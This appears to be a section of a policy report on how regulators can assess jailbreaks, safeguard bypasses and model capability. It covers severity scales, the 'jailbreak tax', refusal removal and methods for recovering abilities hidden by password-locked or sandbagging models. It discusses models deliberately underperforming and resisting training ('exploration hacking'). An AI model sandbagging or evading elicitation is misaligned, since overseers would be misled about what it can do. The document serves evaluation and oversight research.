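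The calculation can also show how quickly a developer must respond. In a simulation with example values, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, so a developer who could fix or restrict the system within one month would have been fast enough. That result depends on attacks taking weeks. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. They also call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain values and admit that some of its assumptions are false. The calculation is more useful for identifying which input people disagree about than for producing a number that a regulator could enforce.

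### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Regulators and companies often have to respond to a single jailbreak long before anyone has estimated annual risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. Minor jailbreaks mostly unblock only requests in the classifier margin, which a filter blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock one specific dangerous behaviour.

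Anthropic later published an early draft of a more detailed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

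| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts | Attackers can already get the same help from other tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill with AI | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
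| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The total sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise, for instance if the model has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain because an attacker still needs expertise to pick out the good answers.

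If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, even if the technique is public, takes no effort and works on everything.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same discovery by a jailbroken model today would provide no gain, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

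Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Amazon's report of a Fable 5 jailbreak, arguing that weaker models could reproduce the output. This comparison helps a regulator avoid treating every alarming answer as a new danger, but the result depends heavily on when the tools used for comparison became available. A regulator who re-tests a model months after release may find that newer tools now offer the same help, so the jailbreak scores low even though it would have been serious at launch. To judge whether the developer acted properly at launch, the regulator should compare the output with what tools could do at that time.

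The other choice is which tools to include in the comparison. Each of the four chatbots that GAO tested offered a real gain in speed over a library, but may have offered none over the other three. The draft scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not apply to GAO's tests, but the same problem would arise with hacking tools. If every company's model can be the benchmark for every other, each jailbreak could score zero even as attackers as a group become much better equipped.

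The scale measures the urgency of a jailbreak better than it measures the quality of safeguards. A regulator's own jailbreak would get the minimum score for discoverability if the regulator kept it secret, regardless of the quality of the developer's work. Similarly, CJS-0 means that the output gave attackers nothing extra, but the result is still a bypass finding if the filter let through something its developer meant to block.

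The draft's choices deserve some suspicion because a developer wrote it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary from the security industry, calls the four axes a solid foundation but says that a scale maintained by the companies it rates will have a credibility problem. It also objects that the axes leave out the setting, so a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems could get the same score. CVSS, the standard severity score in software security, has a similar problem because it takes no account of whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. The commentary's author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a security non-profit, to run the jailbreak scale, and discloses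 being a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project.

CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a standing process for handling jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its universality, its depth, the danger of what it unlocks and how many people could obtain it. Under this proposal too, capabilities that are already available would count as less dangerous, but their availability would not end the assessment.

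### If every system can be bypassed

A developer can respond to a bypass finding by arguing that it proves nothing, because testers eventually get past every system. UK AISI's record supports that premise, and so does a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. As Resilient Cyber describes it, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt.

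If the finding is only that a bypass exists, the developer is largely right. If experts with unlimited time get past 99% of well-protected systems and 100% of badly protected ones, the regulator learns almost nothing from a success about which kind it has tested. But if they get past 5% of the well-protected systems and 80% of the badly protected ones within one hour, a bypass in that time makes the odds that the safeguards are poor 16 times higher. These figures are invented, but the measured range from 10 minutes to more than seven hours suggests that time limits do distinguish between systems. Vassilev's result doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns whether a successful prompt exists, not how long it takes to find.

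Differences between defences also persist under more determined attacks, at least in the layered-defence experiments. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 72 of the 100 behaviours with no defence and on 48 with the layered one, so the layered defence still helped, but much less than the fixed attacks had suggested. Such comparisons are fair only if the attacker adapts to each defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks, and it reports results only from attackers who know which defence they face.

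Imperfect safeguards can also be worth having because they delay misuse. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems postpone the point when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely accessible, which gives others time to prepare. A published universal jailbreak can end that delay quickly, because the next attacker only has to copy it. The regulator should therefore record both how long its testers took to find a jailbreak and how long the developer takes to fix it once it is reported.

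None of these comparisons shows how strong safeguards need to be. Stopping 52 attacks in 100 is better than stopping 28, but could still be far from enough for a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon. GovAI says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and outlines combined "safeguard levels" that would rate a deployment against different kinds of attacker. Until regulators settle on something similar, they can show fairly convincingly that a system is easier to bypass than its developer claimed or than competitors' systems. They will find it much harder to show that its safeguards are inadequate, because that also depends on what the model can do once someone bypasses them.

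## What a jailbroken model's answers show about its capability

A jailbroken model's answers are evidence of what it can do, but good answers are stronger evidence than bad ones. If the model solves a hard problem that it is very unlikely to have solved by luck, it has the ability to solve that problem. If it answers badly, it may lack the ability, or the jailbreak may have worsened its performance. A score under a jailbreak is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, which may be much higher.

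Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same argument about capability tests in general. A success proves that the capability is there, but a failure sets no upper limit, because the testers may have under-elicited the model, as Meta did in its cybersecurity tests. They add that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but that the score may be a poor guide to its performance in real attacks, which don't come from a question set.

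Mahran (2026) formalizes this asymmetry in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can draw every distinction its examiner can, and knows how the examiner judges answers, can imitate a weaker model without leaving any trace. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one this way, because it must give the same answer to two questions that look identical to it. A jailbreak gets past refusals, but a model that underperforms on purpose could continue to do so.

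### Good answers that prove less than they seem to

A correct answer can be a lucky guess. A model guessing at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but it would get ten in a row right only about once in a million attempts. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 12 commercial models, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of the chemistry questions correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer to only about a quarter of them.

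It is almost impossible to guess a long procedure correctly, but a model can easily write one that is wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The published example broke off just as the model seemed to be giving instructions for a bomb. When they ran the jailbreak themselves and read the full answers, they found nothing usable. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) likewise found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which the model makes up false content.

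A correct answer may also be memorised. If the question and its answer were in the training data, a correct reply shows only that the model can reproduce that text, and it might fail if the tester changed one detail. This is a particular risk with public benchmarks, and testers can reduce it by writing new questions. A memorised answer doesn't refute a developer's claim that the model can't solve new problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. If the text itself is dangerous, though, a user who obtains it poses the same risk to the public whether or not the model memorised it.

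The tester's expertise is harder to rule out. Suppose a virologist jailbreaks a chatbot, phrases the request precisely, notices an error in the first reply and prompts the model to correct it. The final answer shows what a virologist can do with the model, but a beginner might have stopped at the error. Jin and colleagues drew their prompts partly from expert-selected material, and they accept that their results describe a non-expert with structured help rather than one working alone.

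Choosing the best of several answers can take knowledge. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of three models. Taking the best answer to each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99, but an attacker can only do that by recognising which answer is best. That was feasible for these requests because they had chosen questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. A beginner would have much more trouble comparing 37 versions of an advanced laboratory procedure.

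A regulator should keep full transcripts, including failed attempts, so that others can see what the tester contributed. If the developer's claim was about beginners, someone with a beginner's knowledge should ask the follow-up questions and choose which of the model's answers to use.

### Deciding whether an answer is correct

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to jailbreaks into five groups: refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Only a success is good evidence of the capability, but an incorrect answer can still be evidence that the jailbreak got past the safeguards. A regulator who records only "jailbroken" or "not jailbroken" can't tell these two results apart. When Liu and colleagues checked answers by hand, a widely used AI grader turned out to have overstated the success rate by an average of 27%.

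Testers use AI graders because experts are slow and expensive. To see how far the two differ, Jin and colleagues asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to give each of 50 harmful answers a score out of 100, without telling them which model had written it. The experts' scores averaged about 42 and the AI grader's about 60. The grader ranked the answers in broadly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. A regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold needs the absolute score.

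Graders can also be too lenient. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same responses to eight AI graders. One found no compliant answers among 900 responses, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of items, so the overall agreement rate alone would not have revealed the failure. On the main sets of responses, the choice of grader changed the reported compliance rate by a factor of 22 to 25.

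Better grading methods mostly don't test whether an answer is true. Souly and colleagues give a refusal zero and score any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is. Their scores were far closer to human judgement than counting every non-refusal as a success, which overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes text unrelated to the original request before grading. Its grader matched human labels on 97% of 330 answers, none of them plain refusals. But the labellers had checked whether each answer showed an understanding of the request and was complete, clear and on topic. An answer can meet those criteria, or sound specific and convincing, and still fail in a laboratory.

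To judge a model's capability, the regulator needs graders who know the right answer or can work it out. Grading is difficult for weapons questions because few people have the expertise and trying out the procedure may be dangerous or illegal. Researchers have partly avoided the problem by studying how jailbreaks affect performance on harmless questions with known answers.

### The jailbreak tax

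Souly and colleagues ran two early experiments of this kind. They applied their 37 jailbreaks to a model that didn't refuse requests, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreaks. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower performance most.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

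jailbreak tax = (baseline score − jailbroken score) / baseline score

The baseline is the model's score when nothing makes it refuse and no jailbreak alters the question. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a baseline of 64.6% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and averaged 39.1% under 28 jailbreaks. The tax, which is the share of the baseline score lost, is therefore (64.6 − 39.1) / 64.6, or about 39%.

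On multiple-choice tests, the formula understates the loss. Even if the jailbreaks had reduced Haiku to pure guessing, it would still have scored about 25%, and the formula would have given a loss of only 61%. Counting only the part of the score above 25% raises Haiku's measured loss from 39% to 64%.

Nikolić and colleagues needed questions with known answers that a model would refuse, so that they could compare its scores with and without refusals. They made Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions by telling some models not to answer and training others to decline. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers the same. As a control, they also rewrote the problems with unicorns and magic potions. They kept a harmful version only if the model solved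 its unicorn version, so that odd wording alone could not explain a later failure.

The researchers then tried eight jailbreaks. Some barely reduced accuracy, which shows that teaching the models to refuse had not damaged their underlying ability. The worst reduced accuracy on maths problems by up to 92%. With Claude, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A grader looking for a fluent, cooperative reply would have passed one jailbroken model's detailed explanation, which concluded that one worker earned 7 kilograms of cargo more than another when the right answer was 20.

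Three of their other results complicate the interpretation. Jailbreaks that worked more often did not clearly reduce performance more, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Performance did not clearly fall more on hard maths problems than on easy ones. The drop was also about as large for the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, as for the smallest, with 8 billion.

Huang and colleagues object that harmless subjects such as maths may not represent real malicious requests, so the exact percentages may not carry over to weapons questions. The experiments still show that a jailbreak can drastically lower a model's performance, so a bad answer from a jailbroken model is poor evidence that the model lacks the capability.

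### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger test in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people with experience of attacking deployed safeguards, not from academic papers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would try to do.

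Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline score, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The table gives their percentage scores, averaged over all the jailbreaks, and the losses calculated from the formula.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: baseline → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: baseline → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 5.5% |
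| WMDP Bio (weapons-related biology) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 24.5% |

Most of Opus's average loss came from the cloning test. On the other four tests, it lost about 3.5% on average. Even on cloning, jailbroken Opus did far better than unjailbroken Haiku. At maximum thinking, jailbroken Opus also beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, so jailbreaking Opus would still have given an attacker a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5.

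Jailbroken models seem to perform worse partly because a jailbreak can make the question harder to understand. In a sample of transcripts, models that understood the question usually answered it well, and Opus 4.5 understood some altered questions that Haiku could not. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more.

Jailbreaking reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differ in other ways. If the pattern is real, a jailbroken model's answers to factual questions are a better guide to its full ability than its answers to problems with many steps.

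The averages are a poor guide to any particular jailbreak. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so a regulator could not use them on the deployed system. The most effective one got 92 to 100% of 25 prohibited biology requests past the filters, depending on the model, and lowered scores on the harmless tests by less than 5%. Others that often got through lowered the model's performance by about a third. A regulator can measure how much its own jailbreak lowers performance by asking the deployed system harmless questions with known answers, first without the jailbreak and then with it.

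Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful to attackers. Anthropic does not obviously benefit from this result, since it removes an argument developers could have used to play down a successful jailbreak.

The newer result is harder to reconcile with the finding by Nikolić and colleagues that jailbreaks reduced the performance of larger models as much as that of smaller ones. The two groups used different models, tasks and jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks from 2025 that reduced performance most are not among the 28. Zhu and colleagues also searched for the best prompt for each jailbreak, which recovers some of the lost performance. Their result is the better guide to current models because it covers more jailbreaks and stronger models, but it doesn't show that the performance loss becomes small for every jailbreak as models improve.

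### Long tasks

Many harmful projects would take more than one answer. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 carry out open-ended biology research as an agent, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by between under 2% and about 76%. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8 to 15% for the same model on single questions.

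This suggests that a jailbroken agent's poor performance is weak evidence of inability, even with a strong model. But the 40% figure is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single answers, and the agents followed the adapted instructions only part of the time. One jailbreak that had reduced performance very little on single questions reduced it much more here, apparently because it interfered with the task instructions. A jailbreak designed for agents might reduce performance much less.

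### How much a jailbroken score now reveals

The size of the tax determines how far a model's real ability may lie above its jailbroken score. Rearranging the formula gives

baseline score = jailbroken score / (1 − jailbreak tax)

Suppose a jailbroken model scores 50%. If its tax were 33.1%, the average for Haiku, its baseline would be about 75%, and it could be far more capable than its score suggests. If its tax were 7.7%, as for Opus at maximum thinking, its baseline would be about 54%. It would then have shown nearly all it can do on that kind of question, at least with the prompts and tools the testers used.

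A regulator can therefore learn more about a leading model's capability from a successful jailbreak than it could in 2024. Back then, a developer could plausibly blame disappointing answers on a clumsy jailbreak, and nobody could tell how much better the model might have done. Testers now see close to normal performance from the strongest models on factual questions. UK AISI similarly found that jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The change depends more on a model's strength than on its release date, so poor answers from a small, cheap model released today may still reflect the jailbreak rather than the model's capability.

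Bad answers are more informative when the jailbreak barely lowers the model's performance on harmless questions. If a strong model repeatedly fails factual questions under such a jailbreak, the jailbreak is unlikely to be the cause. The result still isn't an upper bound on the model's capability, because better elicitation might produce better answers or the model might be deliberately underperforming.

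The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect the trend to hold for other companies' models but had not checked. The strongest model they tested, Opus 4.6, is older and weaker than Fable 5. They used harmless questions as a proxy and assume that losses on them carry over to harmful requests. With half of the prompting methods, the model also saw the answer options in a separate message without any jailbreak. A filter might have blocked that message if the subject had been dangerous.

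Most importantly, the questions were multiple choice. A jailbroken model that still picks the right option 88% of the time has kept its knowledge of biology, but it may have lost more of its ability to plan an experiment or correct a mistake. A leading model's jailbroken score is now a fairly close estimate of what the model knows, so a regulator can use it to check a developer's claim about that knowledge. If the claim is about long practical work, the regulator can rely on the jailbroken model's successes, but its failures are very weak evidence that the original model lacks the ability.

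## Testing the model with its refusals removed

A regulator who wants evidence of what a model can't do has to test it with its refusals removed. Testers then don't need a jailbreak, which can itself lower the model's score, so a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. But a model can also fail because it lacks a tool, misreads the question or runs out of time, and testers have to address each of these problems separately.

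### From removing refusals to scoring answers

To avoid mistaking refusal for inability, testers start by getting a helpful-only version from the developer or, if they have the weights, by training the refusals out themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and also trained in biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Removing refusals can damage a model, which would again lead testers to underestimate its capability. They should check that scores on harmless questions hold up, as OpenAI did with the science benchmark GPQA.

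The next step is to supply the tools and computing time that a real attacker would have. Without them, the test measures only the model itself, and an attacker may do much better. Much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from a web browser, which hardly helped with hacking challenges. In those challenges, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. A tool can also inflate a score, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions.

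Testers then tune the prompts, so that they don't mistake a badly worded prompt for a missing skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The best wording differs between models, so prompts that suited last year's model may understate what this year's can do. The prompt must not supply the skill itself, so testers can ask a model to translate French like a professional but can't give it a French–English dictionary.

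Testers have to read the transcripts before trusting the scores. Even a helpful-only model may occasionally decline or give a deliberately vague answer, and an automatic grader will mark that as wrong. Transcripts also show failures that have little to do with the subject being tested. In the hacking challenges, gpt-oss often wasted time on slow commands, used its tools incorrectly or abandoned promising approaches too early. Testers can fix some of these problems with a better set-up and rerun the test.

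The last step is scoring, where the main risk of underestimation comes from allowing too few attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The regulator should therefore base the number of attempts on the kind of attacker the developer's claim was about.

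### How much hidden ability testers can recover

Even a careful test may miss an ability, and testers normally have no independent measure of what the model can do. Researchers address this by deliberately hiding an ability and checking how much of it they can recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to bring back the full ability without the password, by training the models further. Such experiments can be compared by the share of the gap they close:

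recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked, 80% with the password and 69% after elicitation, the recovery is 80%.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Poor examples recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. This could seriously limit a regulator if the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the experts writing the examples. In many cases, rewarding the model's better answers also recovered most of the ability, provided its starting answers weren't too weak.

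*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared further training, better prompts and steering (altering a model's internal signals while it runs) as ways to recover hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this benchmark, prompts and training could recover them but steering could not, and that only training worked on code. *The Elicitation Game* recommended training, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls the most widely adopted approach.

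Le and colleagues overturned part of that conclusion. Earlier steering had shifted the model's internal signals by a fixed amount, whereas Le and colleagues set a few of them to the level they have when the model is doing its best. On multiple-choice questions, this closed 94 to 101% of the accuracy gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as training did. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the signal passed a threshold and then rose sharply, which explains why a fixed shift often had no effect.

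The method was less reliable elsewhere. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and only 44%. On code, it worked for specialised coding models but was fragile for a general one. It failed completely against circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful material. It also needs examples of the model performing honestly, which a regulator may not have.

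Researchers had made all of these models hide their abilities, and the largest that Le and colleagues unlocked had 32 billion parameters. A model that hid its abilities on its own might be harder to unlock. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether a model could recognise reward-based training and resist it. Such training can only reinforce good answers that the model sometimes gives, so there would be nothing to reinforce if the model never gave one. One of the paper's experiments simulates the biology training that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

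### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking.

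The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat a helpful-only o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, training made little difference, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. No version did better than o3, and all the models scored zero on simulated networks unless they received hints. Other methods the researchers tried in place of reward-based training added at most four percentage points. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

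The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran four further biology tests with OpenAI, and the results were slightly less reassuring. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The paper thanks METR and others for feedback but doesn't say what they advised or whether they thought the tests adequate.

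The design is a good example for regulators to follow because it tests what an attacker could turn the released model into. The conclusion is weaker, because being no better than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was itself below the threshold, and Stein-Perlman had criticised OpenAI for not explaining why it rated o3 that way. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they may not have brought out gpt-oss's full capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. On the other hand, they didn't give rival open models the same training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over those models.

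### "You taught it that"

If a regulator trains a model on biology questions and its score rises from 30% to 70%, the developer can reply that the regulator has built a different model, and that almost any large network would learn the subject from enough examples. This is the strongest objection to direct testing, and the gpt-oss results make it plausible. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to increased ability.

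The answer depends on what it means for a model to have a capability. Philosophers have long explained human abilities by saying that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. The same idea works for a model without assuming that it has intentions, if "trying" means only that the task best explains its output. On this account, a model has a capability if, under some suitable set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries in this sense.

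Testers can check whether a model is trying by changing the question. If the model is really diagnosing a failed experiment, its diagnosis should change when they alter the mistake in the protocol and stay the same when they only reword the protocol.

On this account, a model that refuses hasn't tried, so its refusal is not a failed attempt. Refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries, so removing it doesn't create a skill. The account is harder to apply if no prompt could get the model to try, but that case is rare, since UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. Training in the subject itself is different, because it can change whether the model succeeds when it tries. Strictly speaking, it produces a second model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the first, though the evidence is stronger if the training was slight.

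So the developer's objection is weak if the regulator tested a helpful-only version, and much stronger if it tested a version with extra biology training. In the second case, the regulator needs evidence about what the training did.

### Telling teaching from revealing

One approach is to look for the skill before training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, say that training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within the model's practical reach more frequent, and creates one if it extends that reach. Their argument starts from a standard form of reward-based training that keeps the new model close to the original. In the ideal case, the relative odds of two answers, a and b, change as follows:

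new odds = old odds × exp((reward for a − reward for b) / β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If a correct answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, training has to multiply its odds by 999 to raise its probability to 50%. That would look like a new skill on a test that allows one attempt, although the original model could already produce the answer. If the original probability is zero, no reward can raise it.

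Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu consider only what a model can produce within a limited budget. A regulator could therefore sample the helpful-only model many times before any subject training. If good long answers turn up occasionally, later training probably made them more frequent. This doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing also produces occasional correct answers.

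Another clue is how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. They add up these amounts over the first pass through the data, then subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

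excess description length = Σ (surprise at each example before training on it) − n × (finished model's average surprise on new examples)

Suppose a model's surprise at each answer starts at 2 bits, the figure for guessing among four options, and falls to 0.2 bits after training on 500 examples. If it drops to 0.2 after three examples, the model has absorbed 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits. If it falls steadily across all 500, the model has absorbed about 450 bits. The final scores could be identical, but the quick drop suggests that the model already had the skill, while the steady fall suggests that it learned the skill in training.

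*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap, even though so few parameters can hold little new knowledge.

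The measure has no agreed cut-off, and it depends on the training method. Learning the required answer format can also produce rapid early progress unrelated to the subject. A regulator should keep the training records anyway, because nobody can calculate the measure later without them.

The content of the examples can be better evidence than their number that a model already had a capability. Le and colleagues worked out their adjustment on school science questions, but it also released hidden answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, which those questions could not have taught the model. In the password experiments, some models outperformed the weaker model whose answers they had trained on, so they can't have learned all of their skill from those answers.

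### Suppressed ability and ability the model never had

The developer may claim that the model never learned the dangerous material because the company removed it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8 to 10% of documents, with no visible loss of unrelated ability.

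The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Earlier methods of suppressing an ability after it has formed usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. If a regulator recovers a dangerous skill with a handful of examples, the developer can't plausibly claim that the model lacked the knowledge as these filtered models did.

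In a second, more direct test, the researchers trained the models on general encyclopaedia text with no special connection to biological threats. Dangerous knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed soon returned, but the filtered models still lacked it. A regulator could run the same test, and if the skill came back, the developer could hardly attribute it to the training material. If it didn't come back, that would prove less, because a suppressed skill may need relevant examples to reappear.

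O'Brien and colleagues' pairs of models also show what a good control looks like. The regulator would give the same biology training to the model under test and to another model known to lack the skill. If both improved equally, the training probably taught them the skill. If only the tested model improved, it probably had the skill already. The two models should have similar general capability, since a stronger model may learn faster. The ideal control would be a version of the tested model trained on filtered data, but most developers won't have one. A regulator may have to use an older model instead, which would make the result less certain.

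A control also helps rule out a third explanation, that the model has become better at taking the test. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models' scores often rose after training on deliberately false biology, and suspect that the models had learned to exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering has to be thorough to support a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. Even so, the model did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability relative to o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. O'Brien and colleagues filtered thoroughly, but their models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A claim that such a model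 lacks the knowledge may therefore be misleading if the model has a search tool, even if it is true of the model alone. Their experiments also used small models and mostly factual questions, so they don't show that filtering would stop a leading model from working out the material for itself.

Even if the regulator did teach the model the skill, the developer may still be at fault. When the weights are public, attackers can do the same training, so a careful developer should have considered it, as OpenAI did. The cost of that training then matters more than whether it taught the skill or revealed it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and data for real weapons work might be harder to obtain. When the weights are private and users can't train the model, a skill that only extensive training could produce is weak evidence of danger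 from the released product.

### What access each test needs

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Getting past the deployed safeguards | An ordinary account on the public interface |
| Measuring capability directly | A helpful-only version without filters, or the weights |
| Training the model on the task | The weights, or a training service that accepts the regulator's data |
| Altering its internal signals | The weights |
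| Checking whether training taught the skill | The model before training, full training records and preferably a control model |

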